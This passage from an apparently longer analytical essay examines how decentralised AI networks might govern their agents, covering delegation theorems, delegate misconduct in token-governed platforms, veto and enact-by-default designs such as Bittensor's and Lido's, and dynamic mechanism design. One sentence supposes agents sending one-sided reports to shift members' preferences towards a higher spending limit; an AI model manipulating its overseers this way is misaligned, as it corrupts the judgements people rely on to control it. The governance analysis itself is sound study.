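A delegate who is right 70 per cent of the time does better than the three voters deciding by majority, but this advantage disappears quickly as the group grows. A majority of five such voters is right 68 per cent of the time, and a majority of seven is right 71 per cent of the time. The 101 voters in the jury theorem example were right about 98 per cent of the time, so giving all their votes to this delegate would raise the chance of a wrong decision from about 2 per cent to 30 per cent.

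The delegate does raise the average number of correct votes, from about 61 out of 101 to about 71. But the votes now stand or fall together, so the actual number is always either 101 or 0. If $p_i$ is the chance that voter *i* is right, and voters make their mistakes independently, the variance of the number of correct votes is

$$\sum_i w_i^2\, p_i(1-p_i).$$

The formula squares the weights, so a delegate with ten votes adds a hundred times as much variance as an equally accurate person with one.

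A network can avoid most of this loss by spreading its votes. Twenty-five delegates who are each right 70 per cent of the time, and who each carry about four votes, reach a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time. This matches the full vote of 101 people and spares three-quarters of them the work. Both results depend on voters judging independently.

### What a delegation rule can guarantee

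In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia ask whether any delegation rule reliably beats direct voting on a yes-or-no question with a right answer. Voters may delegate only to acquaintances who are better informed than they are by a set margin. A rule is *local* if each voter's choice depends only on who their acquaintances are and which of them are better informed, with no central authority coordinating the result.

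Kahng and colleagues prove that no local rule has both of the properties they want. The first, *positive gain*, means that delegation raises the chance of a correct decision by some fixed amount in at least some groups of every large size. The second, *do no harm*, means that any loss compared with direct voting shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

The simplest example from Kahng and colleagues is a large group in which everyone is right two-thirds of the time and knows the same person, who is right four-fifths of the time. If all delegate to that person, the group is right four-fifths of the time, while a direct vote would almost always be right. A more cautious rule could forbid delegation by voters who know only one better-informed person. But any rule with positive gain must allow delegation in some situation, such as when *k* of a voter's *m* acquaintances are better informed. Kahng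 and colleagues then construct a network where a great many voters are in that situation and share the same *k* better-informed acquaintances. If each of these *k* people is right with probability *p*, they are all wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$, however large the network becomes.

The probability that popular delegates are all wrong may be small. If three delegates are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. That risk is probably acceptable when a network is setting a reward formula, but perhaps not when it is deciding whether to publish a dangerous model. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that delegation usually does harm.

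Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, reach a more favourable result by letting voters delegate to anyone, since people often know of experts they have never met. In large groups, delegation then does no harm, with high probability, if the largest share of votes held by any one voter shrinks towards zero as the group grows and delegation raises the average competence behind the votes by at least a fixed amount.

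Halpern and colleagues show that several patterns of behaviour meet these conditions. In one, everyone is equally likely to delegate, and those who delegate choose at random among people more competent than themselves. In another, people choose delegates at random from the whole group, but less competent people are more likely to delegate. This still helps because less competent people tend not to vote directly, and the number of votes any delegate collects is at most proportional to the logarithm of the group's size.

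Real voters are unlikely to scatter their votes so widely. The German Pirate Party adopted a liquid democracy platform in 2010, and Halpern and colleagues themselves recall that one member, a linguistics professor, received so many delegations that *Der Spiegel* compared his vote to a decree. Kahng and colleagues cite later research which found that the party's most powerful delegates voted reasonably and didn't abuse their position. But in the DAOs that Tchuente studied, the largest voters typically cast far more than a vanishing share of the votes.

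Voters may also choose delegates for their own benefit rather than for the group's accuracy. *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2018) shows that average accuracy in the worst equilibrium can then range from 50 percentage points below what it would be without delegation to 50 points above. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether a particular network will gain from delegation.

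### When the delegate's knowledge goes out of date

Delegations can become outdated in the same way as the spending limit of 1,000 tokens. Suppose the three voters choose their delegate, then a new kind of agent appears that the delegate doesn't understand well, and the delegate's accuracy falls from 70 to 55 per cent. The voters would now do better by themselves, at 64.8 per cent, but the delegation stays in force until they withdraw it.

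The comparison changes if the new agent confuses the voters as well. If each of 101 voters is right only 45 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 16 per cent of the time, and a delegate who is right 55 per cent of the time is much safer. So the choice depends partly on whose accuracy falls more when the technology changes. Experts whose advantage comes from long experience with older systems may lose most of it, while those who know how to test unfamiliar systems may keep theirs.

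A public event, such as an audit or a misleading report, can change how reliable people are. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) analyses delegations that voters make before such an event. In its example, ordinary voters are right 60 per cent of the time whatever happens. One voter, the star, is always right if the event goes one way but right only 40 per cent of the time if it goes the other. When both outcomes are equally likely, the star is right 70 per cent of the time on average, so everyone delegates to the star and the group does no better than that. If a large group had voted directly, it would almost always have been right.

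A steady delegate can be the better choice even if they are right less often on average. Suppose a large group faces two equally likely cases. Half the voters are right 60 per cent of the time in both cases, while the other half are right 30 per cent of the time in one and always right in the other. The erratic half has the higher average, 65 per cent, but direct voting gives the wrong result about half the time. If each erratic voter delegates to a different steady one, the group is almost always right.

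Gilbert and colleagues' most cautious rule is to delegate only to someone who would do better than the voter in every case. This may leave hardly anyone to choose from, so they also consider candidates who are much better in one case and slightly worse in the other. Suppose one candidate is at least 20 points better than the voter in the first case and at most 10 points worse in the second, while another has the same advantage in the second case and the same limit on how much worse they are in the first. If the voter tosses a coin to choose between them, the voter gains at least 5 points on average in either case. However, delegation may still give too many votes to too few people, so a higher average doesn't by itself make a correct majority more likely.

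These rules require voters to know how candidates compare in each possible situation. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a reputation or certification service could provide this information, but leave open how the service would obtain it. That is a serious gap for AI networks, because nobody has a track record of judging AI systems that don't exist yet.

### Who the delegates are

Fabi and colleagues collected data on 31 token-governed platforms with active delegation. Most provide financial services, and none is an AI network. On the large platforms, delegates compete for votes, and the delegates who hold decisive blocks of votes change often. On the small ones, token holders delegate little and a few people keep most of the power. The turnover on large platforms is some evidence that delegates can lose their positions, though it doesn't alone show that token holders dismissed them for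 poor judgement.

The data are less informative about how many people delegate. Compound has 218,889 token holders and 18,510 delegates, but Aave, another lending service, has 118,655 holders and 151,276 delegates. These counts probably include holders who have named themselves as delegates, which is how holders vote directly on these platforms. Fabi and colleagues also report more than 12 million delegates in total, but their figures for the individual platforms add up to about 1.06 million.

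About 100 professional companies have been identified among the delegates. The largest work on many platforms. Gauntlet, a risk-management firm, is a delegate on seven of them, and two other firms each serve on six. Such firms can spread the cost of expertise over many clients. But their mistakes will also spread, and when members of a network compare their delegates' advice with decisions elsewhere, the same firm may have shaped both.

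### How a good reputation can invite misconduct

A delegate may also understand the technology well and be dishonest. In an early draft, Fabi and colleagues model a platform whose holders repeatedly choose between a leading delegate and a challenger. Holders can't tell which delegates are honest and which are waiting for a chance to empty the treasury.

Let $p_k$ be the probability that holders assign to the leading delegate being malicious after *k* proposals without an attack, and let *q* be the chance that a malicious delegate attacks at any one proposal. Then

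$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \frac{p_{k-1}}{1-p_{k-1}}\,(1-q).$$

If holders start with a suspicion of 20 per cent and *q* is 0.3, five quiet proposals reduce it to 4 per cent.

Holders can pay to investigate the two candidates or rely on what they hear in public. For each holder, the benefit of investigating is

$$P \times (1-\theta) \times \Delta,$$

where *P* is the chance that their vote decides the contest, $\theta$ is the chance that public information would have led them to the better candidate anyway, and $\Delta$ is how much more the better candidate is worth to them. Suppose *P* is 0.01, $\theta$ is 0.7 and $\Delta$ is 1,000 tokens. Investigating is then worth 3 tokens, and a holder will do it if it costs 2. As suspicion falls, the danger of keeping a bad delegate seems smaller and so does $\Delta$. At 500 tokens, investigating is worth only 1.5, and the holder stops.

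The malicious delegate can then attack with little risk of losing the contest first. The treasury empties, the token's price falls, and holders install a new delegate whom they watch closely, so the cycle begins again. Growth makes the problem worse because the chance of casting a decisive vote is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. Quadrupling the number of voters therefore roughly halves each voter's benefit from investigating, while the treasury becomes more tempting to attack.

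Demanding good work isn't enough to protect holders. In the model, malicious delegates work harder than honest ones, because a more successful platform has more to steal. They can also return under a new name after an attack. A delegate whose reputation is collapsing is dangerous too, since someone who expects to lose the position soon has less reason to delay an attack.

Some field evidence fits this account. Fabi and colleagues found 15 attempts to divert treasury funds through votes, of which 10 succeeded, mostly where few members were paying attention. The attackers typically weakened the voting thresholds or took over control rights before trying to take the money. But the draft describes the attackers as delegates in one passage and as previously unaffiliated outsiders in another. If they were outsiders, the incidents show that inattention is dangerous, but not that a good reputation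 caused the inattention.

The model also assumes that everyone notices misconduct once it happens. A delegate in an AI network could do something much harder to spot, such as supporting a reward formula that favours their own hardware. Holders might then never become suspicious again, and the delegate could carry on indefinitely.

Fabi and colleagues propose paying delegates mainly in tokens that they can't sell for some time and that they forfeit if they misbehave. They would judge delegates by independent audits and by how their decisions turned out, since counting votes and proposals rewards mere activity. They also recommend fewer and more informative proposals, so that delegates can't earn trust through trivial decisions. In their simulations, larger token payments reduced attacks at first, but the effect levelled off because issuing more tokens lowered the value of each. If delegates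 have permanent, verified identities, a network can also defer part of their pay and exclude offenders for good, but this removes the anonymity that many participants want.

### Limits on a delegation

The simplest protection against stale delegations is to let them expire. Assuming votes occur at a steady rate, the delegate whose accuracy drops from 70 to 55 per cent does better over the whole term than a vote among the three holders only if it is up to date for at least 65 per cent of that term. If the new agent appears after four months, the delegation should last no more than about six months.

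A fixed term for delegations is crude, because nobody knows when the next important capability will arrive. A network could instead cancel delegations whenever it adopts a new model, but holders who forget to renew would go unrepresented, and votes might fail for lack of a quorum. Expiry also does little against misconduct, because people who trust a delegate will renew without checking. In Fabi and colleagues' model, holders stop investigating because of that same trust.

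Holders can also delegate by subject, for example to a miner on reward formulas and a security researcher on agents' permissions. According to Interaktive Demokratie's *Modeling Liquid Democracy* (2026), practical systems combine this with the right to revoke or reassign delegations. But someone has to decide which subject a proposal belongs to, and a software upgrade may belong to all of them. Separate delegates can also make conflicting decisions, such as when one approves an agent on condition that the network monitors it and another refuses to fund the monitoring.

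Capping the number of votes any voter can receive limits concentration directly. Kahng and colleagues show that a central program can achieve both positive gain and no harm with such a cap, provided that no voter is almost certain to be right or wrong. In their proof the cap grows with the number of voters *n*, but more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is only about 3.7 for a million voters. This figure gives an idea of how little concentration the proof allows, though the expression describes a rate of growth and doesn't set the actual cap.

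Halpern and colleagues object that such a cap needs a central planner to monitor and control delegations, which is a poor fit for a network meant to have no one in charge. Brubach, Ballarin and Nazeer (2022) also prove, in *Characterizing Properties and Trade-offs of Centralized Delegation Mechanisms in Liquid Democracy*, that centrally run rules can't satisfy certain sets of desirable properties at once. Kahng and colleagues describe a milder approach from later research, in which each voter names several acceptable delegates and a program chooses among them to keep the largest weight held by any delegate down.

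Caps on delegated votes are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, since a popular delegate can open a second account. They can also strengthen the largest token holders, because they don't apply to tokens that people own themselves. A cap may therefore restrain a delegate who represents thousands of small holders while leaving a single rich holder as powerful as before.

Paying delegates makes it easier for people without a fortune or a commercial interest to do the work. Fabi and colleagues report that Uniswap, a trading platform, pays up to $6,000 a month in its own tokens to delegates who meet set standards of participation. Polygon, a blockchain network, paid 14 active delegates between $624 and $10,519 a quarter in 2025. Such payments can ensure that delegates take part, but participation is one of the low-effort signals that Fabi and colleagues warn against. An AI network would do better to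 pay for published tests of new models, which holders and rival delegates could check.

Even a well-informed holder may react too late. Withdrawing a delegation doesn't change a ballot the delegate has already cast, and many of these platforms have short formal voting periods. A default delegation of the kind Brill and colleagues describe lets holders overrule their delegate by voting themselves, if they hear of the proposal in time. Otherwise, they can respond only during the delay before an approved change takes effect.

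## The case for letting changes proceed unless participants block them

Under *enact by default*, that delay is the members' chance to block a change, and those who have no objection needn't do anything.

Most changes to a working network are routine. Suppose developers propose 40 in a quarter, of which 38 are harmless and two would do real damage. If each change needs 17 votes in favour, members must cast at least 646 votes to pass the harmless ones. If each goes ahead unless 17 members object, they need only 34 votes to block the two harmful ones. In Tchuente's data on DAOs, participation began to lag at about nine proposals a quarter, far fewer than 40.

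Somebody still has to read all 40, but a few watchers can do that and warn the rest. If five watchers each have an independent 60 per cent chance of spotting a harmful change, the chance that at least one spots it is $1 - 0.4^5$, or about 99 per cent. A majority vote among five people of that accuracy is right only 68 per cent of the time. Watchers don't cast votes for anyone else, so a dishonest one can do little worse than keep quiet or raise a false alarm. But false alarms use up attention, and members still have to tell good warnings from bad ones.

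A quorum, which some people prefer to treating silence as consent, can make silence count as opposition. Suppose a network of 100 members requires at least 33 to vote, and 30 members support a proposal while 20 oppose it. The opponents lose by 30 to 20 if they vote, but if they don't, turnout is only 30 and the proposal fails. Helius' *Solana Governance* reports this kind of strategic absence in a vote on Solana, a large blockchain.

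### Who can block what

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term *veto player* for any person or body that must agree before a change can be made. He showed that adding veto players never makes change easier, and that change tends to get harder as their preferences move apart. The three members described earlier preferred daily spending limits of 200, 1,000 and 5,000 tokens per agent. If each has a veto, any existing limit between 200 and 5,000 stays in place, because the validator blocks increases and the miner blocks cuts. They would all agree to a change only if the existing limit were outside that range.

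Networks rarely give every member a veto. They let a large enough group block a change, and the designer has to decide how large. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed that a group's power to exclude options should grow with its size. Under his *proportional veto*, if there are $n$ voters and $m$ options, a group of $t$ voters can exclude

$$\left\lceil \frac{mt}{n} \right\rceil - 1$$

options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With four options, a group needs more than a quarter of the voters to exclude one, more than half to exclude two, and more than three-quarters to exclude three.

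Suppose six miners and four validators are choosing whether a new agent's computing budget should be unlimited, high, low or zero. The miners all rank the options in that order, and the validators all rank them in reverse. A majority vote gives the agent an unlimited budget, the validators' worst result. Under the proportional veto, the validators can exclude one option, and they exclude the unlimited budget. The miners can exclude two, and they exclude zero and low. The agent gets a high budget, which is the miners' second choice and the validators' third, so the validators avoid their worst result. Moulin proved that at least one option always remains.

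Whoever writes the list can exploit the rule. If someone adds five near-copies of the unlimited budget, six of the nine options are unlimited, and the validators can exclude only three of them. The miners can exclude five options, which is enough to remove the other three, so the agent gets an unlimited budget after all.

When members of an ordinary network block a proposal, the existing rule stays in force. Under Moulin's proportional veto, the existing rule is one of the options, so a large enough group can exclude it too.

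### Three approvers and 32 reviewers

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) contains a detailed design for letting changes proceed unless participants block them. The design would cover every operation that needs full authority over the blockchain, including upgrades to its code.

1. A member of the Proposers, an appointed group of up to 20 people, submits a change.
2. The three members of the Triumvirate have seven days to vote. Two votes in favour send the change to review. Two votes against end it, and so does the deadline.
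3. A body of at most 32 reviewers then votes during a delay that starts at 24 hours. Objections can extend it to 48 hours.
4. If at least 75 per cent of reviewers vote in favour, the change takes effect in the next block of transactions. If at least 51 per cent vote against, the software cancels it. Otherwise it takes effect when the delay ends.

A proposal therefore ends if the Triumvirate does not respond, but is enacted if the reviewers do not respond. A plain-language guide for Bittensor users calls the second outcome "Apathy".

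The reviewers come from two 16-member bodies, which the software refills every 60 days. The Economic body consists of the validators with the highest average stake over time. The Building body consists of the owners of the subnets whose tokens have the highest average prices, excluding subnets less than 180 days old. Someone who sits in both gets only one vote. Miners and users have no seats of their own.

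The software fixes the list of voters when the review opens, and Bittensor's description of the code confirms that the percentages are still based on this list, so reviewers who don't vote count towards the total. With 32 reviewers, 24 votes in favour speed up a change and 17 against cancel it. If 16 reviewers object and the other 16 don't vote, the change goes ahead, because 50 per cent is not enough to cancel it. If four people sat in both bodies, there would be 28 voters, and the numbers needed would fall to 21 and 15.

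Counting only the votes cast would reverse that result. According to Cosmos' *Concepts*, members of blockchains that use the Cosmos software can veto a proposal if more than a third of the votes cast are "no with veto". Sixteen such votes out of 16 would be more than enough, provided turnout met the quorum.

Under Bittensor's method, the outcome depends heavily on how many reviewers vote in time. Suppose all 32 reviewers would oppose a change if they read it. If each had a 50 per cent chance of voting in time, they would cancel the change 43 per cent of the time; at 70 per cent, they would cancel it about 99 per cent of the time. These figures assume that reviewers miss votes independently, but a holiday or a misleading summary could affect many of them at once.

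Reviewers may also have less than 24 hours. According to the documentation in Bittensor's code, net support shortens the delay in the same way that net opposition lengthens it. Let $a$ be the share of reviewers in favour and $b$ the share against, and let $f$ be a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The delay in hours is then

$$\begin{cases} 24\left[1 - f\left(\dfrac{a-b}{0.75}\right)\right] & \text{if } a \ge b,\\[2ex] 24\left[1 + f\left(\dfrac{b-a}{0.51}\right)\right] & \text{if } b > a. \end{cases}$$

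If 12 reviewers vote in favour and none against, net support is halfway to the 75 per cent threshold. A straight-line $f$ would cut the delay to 12 hours, and the planned curve would cut it further because it is steeper at the start. The change takes effect once the time elapsed exceeds the shortened delay. So 12 early supporters could end the review before a more careful colleague had read the code, even though the stated threshold for speeding up a change is 24.

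An earlier Bittensor plan would have let either body cancel a change by itself with a simple majority, or nine of its 16 members, although the developers hadn't settled how to count the votes. Combining the two counts left one potential veto player instead of two, so all 16 subnet owners could object and still lose unless a validator outside their group joined them.

Bittensor's published design sets the same time limits for a minor adjustment as for a rewrite of the whole network, and only the votes change the delay. This doesn't match TAO Daily's trade-press article *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, which describes the system as fast on routine items and slow on structural ones. According to the code's documentation, up to 20 proposals can be active at once, with up to five from one proposer, so a cooperative Triumvirate could send the reviewers a large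 batch to read in a day.

None of this is in force. Developers merged the code into a development branch in June 2026, but Bittensor said in August that the design was not yet running on the main network. None of the upgrades listed in Bittensor's *Releases* up to October 2026 introduces it. Blockworks reports that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves aims for full decentralisation by about December 2027. Even after deployment, the review stage will not constrain the Triumvirate until the two reviewing bodies have members.

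### Time to leave

Bittensor would let its leading validators and subnet owners block changes, whereas Lido gives a veto to its depositors, whose money is at risk. Lido stakes ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for these depositors, who receive a token called stETH in return. Holders of a separate token, LDO, govern the service. As The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* explains, only LDO holders can propose changes or vote in favour of them, so they could approve something that harms depositors. Lido's *LDO+stETH dual governance*, an early discussion of the design, treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which decision-makers have different interests from the people they are supposed to serve.

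LDO holders adopted *dual governance* in mid-2025 to deal with this problem. Normally, an approved change waits three days before anyone can execute it, according to Lido's guide. A depositor who objects can put stETH into an escrow, a program that holds tokens under fixed rules. According to Lido's *Dual Governance*, once objectors have deposited 1 per cent of all stETH, the wait becomes at least five days, and it lengthens up to 45 days as they deposit more. At 10 per cent, a "rage quit" begins, and LDO holders can't execute any decision until the objectors have withdrawn everything in the escrow.

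*LIP-28*, Lido's formal proposal, describes the delay as growing in proportion to the deposits. If it grows linearly between the thresholds, depositing 5.5 per cent of stETH causes a delay of 25 days. LDO holders can still submit approved proposals during the delay, but they can't carry them out.

The delay has to be this long because Ethereum processes withdrawals through a single queue, which can take weeks or months when many people leave together. Three days' notice is of little use to a depositor who needs two months to withdraw. Any network that relies on exit for protection needs a delay longer than the time people take to leave when they all leave at once.

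Objecting can delay a depositor's withdrawal. A depositor who has already requested one can put that claim into the escrow, but Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* warns that a rage quit then locks the claim for 60 to 180 days. This discourages frivolous objections, though it may also discourage some people with good reasons to object. Depositors also can't block a change permanently, because LDO holders can go ahead with it after the objectors have left. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* uses an invented takeover as its example of a successful defence, and it remains uncertain how the system would perform in a real one.

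Being able to leave protects some participants in an AI network much better than others. A miner may be able to switch its processors to other paid work within a day. Token holders can sell, but if many sell together, the price falls and the last to sell get the least. Those who leave can also copy the network's code and start a rival. But a person harmed by the network's agents may hold no tokens and have nothing to withdraw.

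Departures also change the network that remains. If the validator who wanted a spending limit of 200 leaves, only the members who prefer limits of 1,000 and 5,000 remain, and neither will argue for a lower one. Depositors who leave a financial service can reasonably say that the remaining members' risks are no longer their concern, but this is harder to say about an AI system that could harm people outside the network.

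### A second chamber that rarely used its veto

Optimism runs a family of blockchains connected to Ethereum. It used to have two chambers, a Token House for holders of its token and a Citizens' House for the people who ran its blockchains, built applications or used them. Under Optimism's *Operating Manual v1.0.1*, once a board of developers approved an upgrade, it took effect after a week unless enough members of the two houses vetoed it.

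The manual recognised four groups of stakeholders (token holders, chains, apps and users), and no group could veto an upgrade alone. A veto by two groups needed support from 17 per cent of the eligible voters in each. The threshold fell to 14 per cent in each group if three took part, and to 11 per cent if all four did. Mild opposition across several groups could therefore block an upgrade that intense opposition in a single group could not.

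After a veto and a week of discussion, the developers could resubmit the upgrade, and the veto thresholds rose to 23, 20 and 17 per cent. A third veto led to a three-week pause. The manual presents the higher thresholds as a way to encourage compromise and prevent gridlock. They also favoured persistent proposers, since objectors needed more support to veto the upgrade a second time.

Optimism treated silence as consent only for some changes. Maintenance work and token grants within an existing programme took effect unless stakeholders vetoed them. But the Optimism Foundation needed a majority vote to spend tokens beyond its initial allowance or to reduce token holders' rights, and changing the rate at which the network issued new tokens required 76 per cent. This division seems sensible because a bad bug fix is usually easier to undo than a loss of rights.

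Opposition stayed far below the veto thresholds in the results on Optimism's voting site. Three proposals that would pass by default drew 0.47, 1.1 and 3.57 per cent opposition, and defeating them required 17 per cent. Optimism (2025) records that a November 2025 upgrade to prepare the network for changes to Ethereum met opposition from 0.60 per cent of delegates' votes and none from the chains.

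These upgrades may have been good, or hardly anyone may have read them. Under enact by default, a proposal passes whether members are content with it or just not paying attention, so a long run without vetoes is weak evidence that the safeguard works. A network could test its reviewers by occasionally submitting a deliberately flawed proposal and withdrawing it before it took effect.

In Optimism's *Governance Update #12*, the Foundation announced that it would pause the Citizens' House indefinitely because participation was low and falling. It suggested that stakeholders might need a vote less, since they could now choose more freely whether to adopt an upgrade and could host their own systems. One member replied that the pause removed a key counterweight to token-weighted voting. The group thresholds therefore describe how Optimism worked before the pause, and the Citizens' House no longer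 exercises a veto.

### When the existing rule is the dangerous one

Blocking a change keeps the existing rule in place, which helps only if that rule is still safe. Suppose the network's ten agents have become fifty, each with a limit of 1,000 tokens a day. The members' views about total risk haven't changed, so the validator now prefers a limit of 40, the token holder 200 and the miner 1,000. The total at risk is 50,000 tokens a day, five times what the token holder will accept and 25 times what the validator will. If each member has a veto, the miner can block any reduction, and it will want one only when there are more than fifty agents.

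This is easier to fix when changes proceed unless enough members block them than when each member has a veto, because the miner would need allies to stop a new limit. But somebody has to propose the limit. 50,000 tokens came to be at risk without anyone submitting a proposal, so the members had nothing to veto.

Bittensor's planned procedure would make it especially difficult for reviewers to respond when an existing rule becomes dangerous. Even if all 32 believed that it had, they could not start the process of changing it. They would need a Proposer to submit a change and two members of the Triumvirate to approve it within seven days. If the Triumvirate did nothing, the rule would stay, because silence counts as consent only in the review stage, after the Triumvirate has explicitly approved the change.

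During a rage quit in Lido's system, LDO holders can't execute any governance decision, even one unrelated to the dispute. In an AI network, a similar freeze could stop members from restricting a dangerous agent while they argued about a reward formula. Emergency powers could get around this, since *Legitimate Overrides* finds that small groups of key-holders typically contain an attack in about half an hour, while on-chain votes take days.

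### Who pays when nobody acts

A network can use different defaults for different changes. Some changes add permissions, such as letting agents launch copies of themselves, while others restrict what AI systems may do, such as lowering a spending limit. The default determines who is disadvantaged when members fail to respond.

| Proposed change | If silence enacts it | If silence rejects it |
|---|---|---|
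| New permission | People exposed to the agents bear a risk that nobody reviewed | Operators and users go without a possibly useful ability |
| New restriction | Operators and users may lose something useful for no good reason | People exposed to the agents remain at risk |

Suppose a harmless permission is worth $G$ to the participants, a harmful one costs them $L$, and a share $h$ of the permissions that people propose are harmful. If nobody reads the proposals, enacting them all is better on average than rejecting them all when

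$$(1-h)\,G > hL, \quad\text{or}\quad h < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If a good change gains 10 tokens and a harmful one loses 10, letting unblocked proposals pass produces a gain on average as long as fewer than half of them are harmful. If a harmful change loses 990 tokens instead, fewer than 1 per cent may be harmful. An adjustment to a reward formula might resemble the first case, while permission for agents to copy themselves could be closer to the second.

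The same calculation gives the opposite result for a restriction. If a needed restriction prevents a loss of 990 tokens and a needless one costs 10, it is worth enacting if the chance that it is needed exceeds 1 per cent. So when the possible harm is large, a network should require active approval for new permissions and let new restrictions take effect unless members block them. These averages may understate the case for this rule, because a permanent loss counts the same in them as a series of small losses with the same total.

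Participants could abuse a process that makes restrictions easy to adopt. A large miner might propose a hardware requirement on safety grounds when its real aim was to drive out smaller competitors. The network could let a restriction take effect quickly but expire after a month unless members confirmed it. This would limit the damage from a false alarm, although a month without income could still ruin a small miner.

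It can also be hard to tell permissions and restrictions apart. A new safety test restricts miners but gives power to whoever runs it, and a software upgrade may relax one limit while tightening another. One cautious approach is to require active approval for any proposal that contains a new permission and let its author submit the restrictions separately. Members would then have to vote more often, which brings back voter fatigue, so a network would probably have to reserve this requirement for powers that are hard to take back.

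Neither default covers an agent that becomes more capable without anyone proposing a change. Chandra and colleagues' expiring licences handle this case better, but an unnoticed danger can last until the licence expires. With a quarterly licence, an agent that learns to copy itself in the first week could keep doing so for nearly three months.

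## Where the assumption of fixed preferences fails

Expiring licences and review periods let participants decide again. But their preferences may have changed by then, partly because of the first decision, and it isn't obvious that the later decision should always replace the earlier one.

Suppose the network still has its original ten agents, and the members vote again on the daily spending limit after a year. The validator and the miner still ask for 200 and 5,000 tokens per agent, but the token holder now asks for 3,000 instead of 1,000. The middle answer is now 3,000, so the limit triples, and the votes don't record why the token holder changed its answer.

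### Four reasons for a different vote

The token holder may have *learned what the systems can do*. It will still risk no more than 10,000 tokens a day, but after a year of records, it is convinced that the agents could lose at most a third of what they are allowed to spend. A limit of 3,000 now seems as safe as a limit of 1,000 did before.

It may have *gained an option*. If an insurer now covers two-thirds of the agents' losses, a limit of 3,000 leaves the same 10,000 tokens at risk. Nobody could have voted for an insured limit a year earlier.

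It may have *changed its values*. Its beliefs about the agents are the same, but it now cares more about growth and accepts a risk of 30,000 tokens a day.

The agents or the earlier decision may also have influenced the decision-maker. Agents that profit from a higher limit may have sent it one-sided reports, or a year of living with the agents may have made the risk feel normal. Such influence can change beliefs as well as values.

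Learning does the least damage to the classical results. The median rule still gives each member a reason to answer honestly, and a new vote updates the limit to reflect the new information. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule is more fragile because it assumes that participants know what each option is worth to them. If the validator has found a flaw that makes an agent less valuable to everyone, the others can't value the agent correctly without the validator's report. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) cites an earlier proof that, in such cases, no mechanism with a single stage of reports can guarantee both honesty and the highest total value. Two-stage mechanisms avoid this result, but give participants only a weak incentive to be honest in the second stage.

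New options can remove guarantees that depended on having only two options or on being able to order the options along a line. A majority vote between two options gives nobody a reason to misreport, but with a third option the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, and members may gain by misreporting. The median rule keeps its guarantee if the new option fits on the existing line, as 3,000 fits between 1,000 and 5,000. An insured limit doesn't fit, because members may disagree about the premium as well as the amount.

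When participants' values change, each vote still measures what they want on the day, but the network no longer has a common standard for comparing results from different periods. Participants may strongly object to a limit they all welcomed a year earlier, and the theory of a single vote gives no reason to prefer either judgement.

An incentive-compatible voting rule gives voters reason to vote honestly however they came to have their preferences, so a network could hold a perfectly truthful vote even if its own agents had produced those preferences. The jury theorem, however, fails if the same agent has persuaded many of the voters.

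All these guarantees cover one vote at a time. If today's decision affects later votes, a voter may have a reason to misreport its preferences today. For example, the token holder might ask for a lower limit than it currently wants, because it expects that a year of free spending would win over the validator, which would then help push next year's limit too high.

### Paying for effects on the future

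*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) handles changing preferences by extending the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule so that participants also pay for the losses they cause others in later periods. In each period, every participant reports its current type, and the mechanism selects the decision with the highest expected total value from then on.

Let $a^*$ be the decision the mechanism makes, and $a^{-i}$ the decision that would be best for the others if participant *i* were absent. Let $v_j(a)$ be what decision $a$ is worth to participant *j* in the current period. Let $W_{-i}(a)$ be the most that the others could expect from the next period onwards, without *i*, once the network has taken decision $a$. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a token due next period. Participant *i* then pays

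$$p_i = \sum_{j \ne i}\big[v_j(a^{-i}) - v_j(a^*)\big] + \delta\big[W_{-i}(a^{-i}) - W_{-i}(a^*)\big].$$

The sum is the others' loss in the current period, and the rest of the formula is their loss later.

Suppose three miners each need a shared cluster of processors for one period, and their jobs are worth 10, 6 and 2 tokens. With the discount factor $\delta$ at 0.9, the best plan is to run the most valuable job first. If its owner were absent, the other two miners could start at once and would get 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.8 tokens. With the owner present, their jobs run one period later and are worth 0.9 × 7.8 = 7.02. The owner therefore pays the difference, 0.78. If the cluster were available for only one period, the owner would pay 6, because the 6-token job could not run at all.

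In Bergemann and Välimäki's model, participants' private information can change from period to period, and decisions can affect how it changes. In one application, bidders learn what a resource is worth to them only by using it, so the choice of who gets it also determines who learns. Bergemann and Välimäki prove that honest reporting is a best response in every period, provided the others are honest, and that nobody does better by leaving. The payments never produce a deficit. Participants may also arrive and depart at random, which suits a network like Subnet 3 better than a fixed list of voters.

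The mechanism can also delay an irreversible decision until it has better information. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, give the example of an object that can be assigned only once, to one of two bidders. Suppose it is worth 6 tokens to the first bidder and, with equal probability, either 10 or nothing to the second, who will learn which in the next period. Assigning the object now yields an expected value of at most 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting yields 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 6) = 7.2, so the mechanism waits. A network deciding whether to publish a model has a similar reason to delay.

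The proof requires that participants' private information is statistically independent, that everyone knows how each type tends to evolve, and that participants value money separately from the outcome, which the original Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule also requires. Changing values make it harder to meet another requirement, about how participants view their own future.

### When someone distrusts their future self

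Suppose a miner gains 2 tokens from each period in which a new agent runs, while a validator loses 3. The network is planning for two periods, which count equally. Everyone knows that one period of exposure to the agent would change the validator, who would then value a second period at 4 tokens.

The mechanism calculates a total of −1 for the first period and 6 for the second, so it runs the agent in both. The validator pays nothing because the miner alone would have made the same choice. By the mechanism's accounting, the validator loses 3 and then gains 4, a net gain of 1 token.

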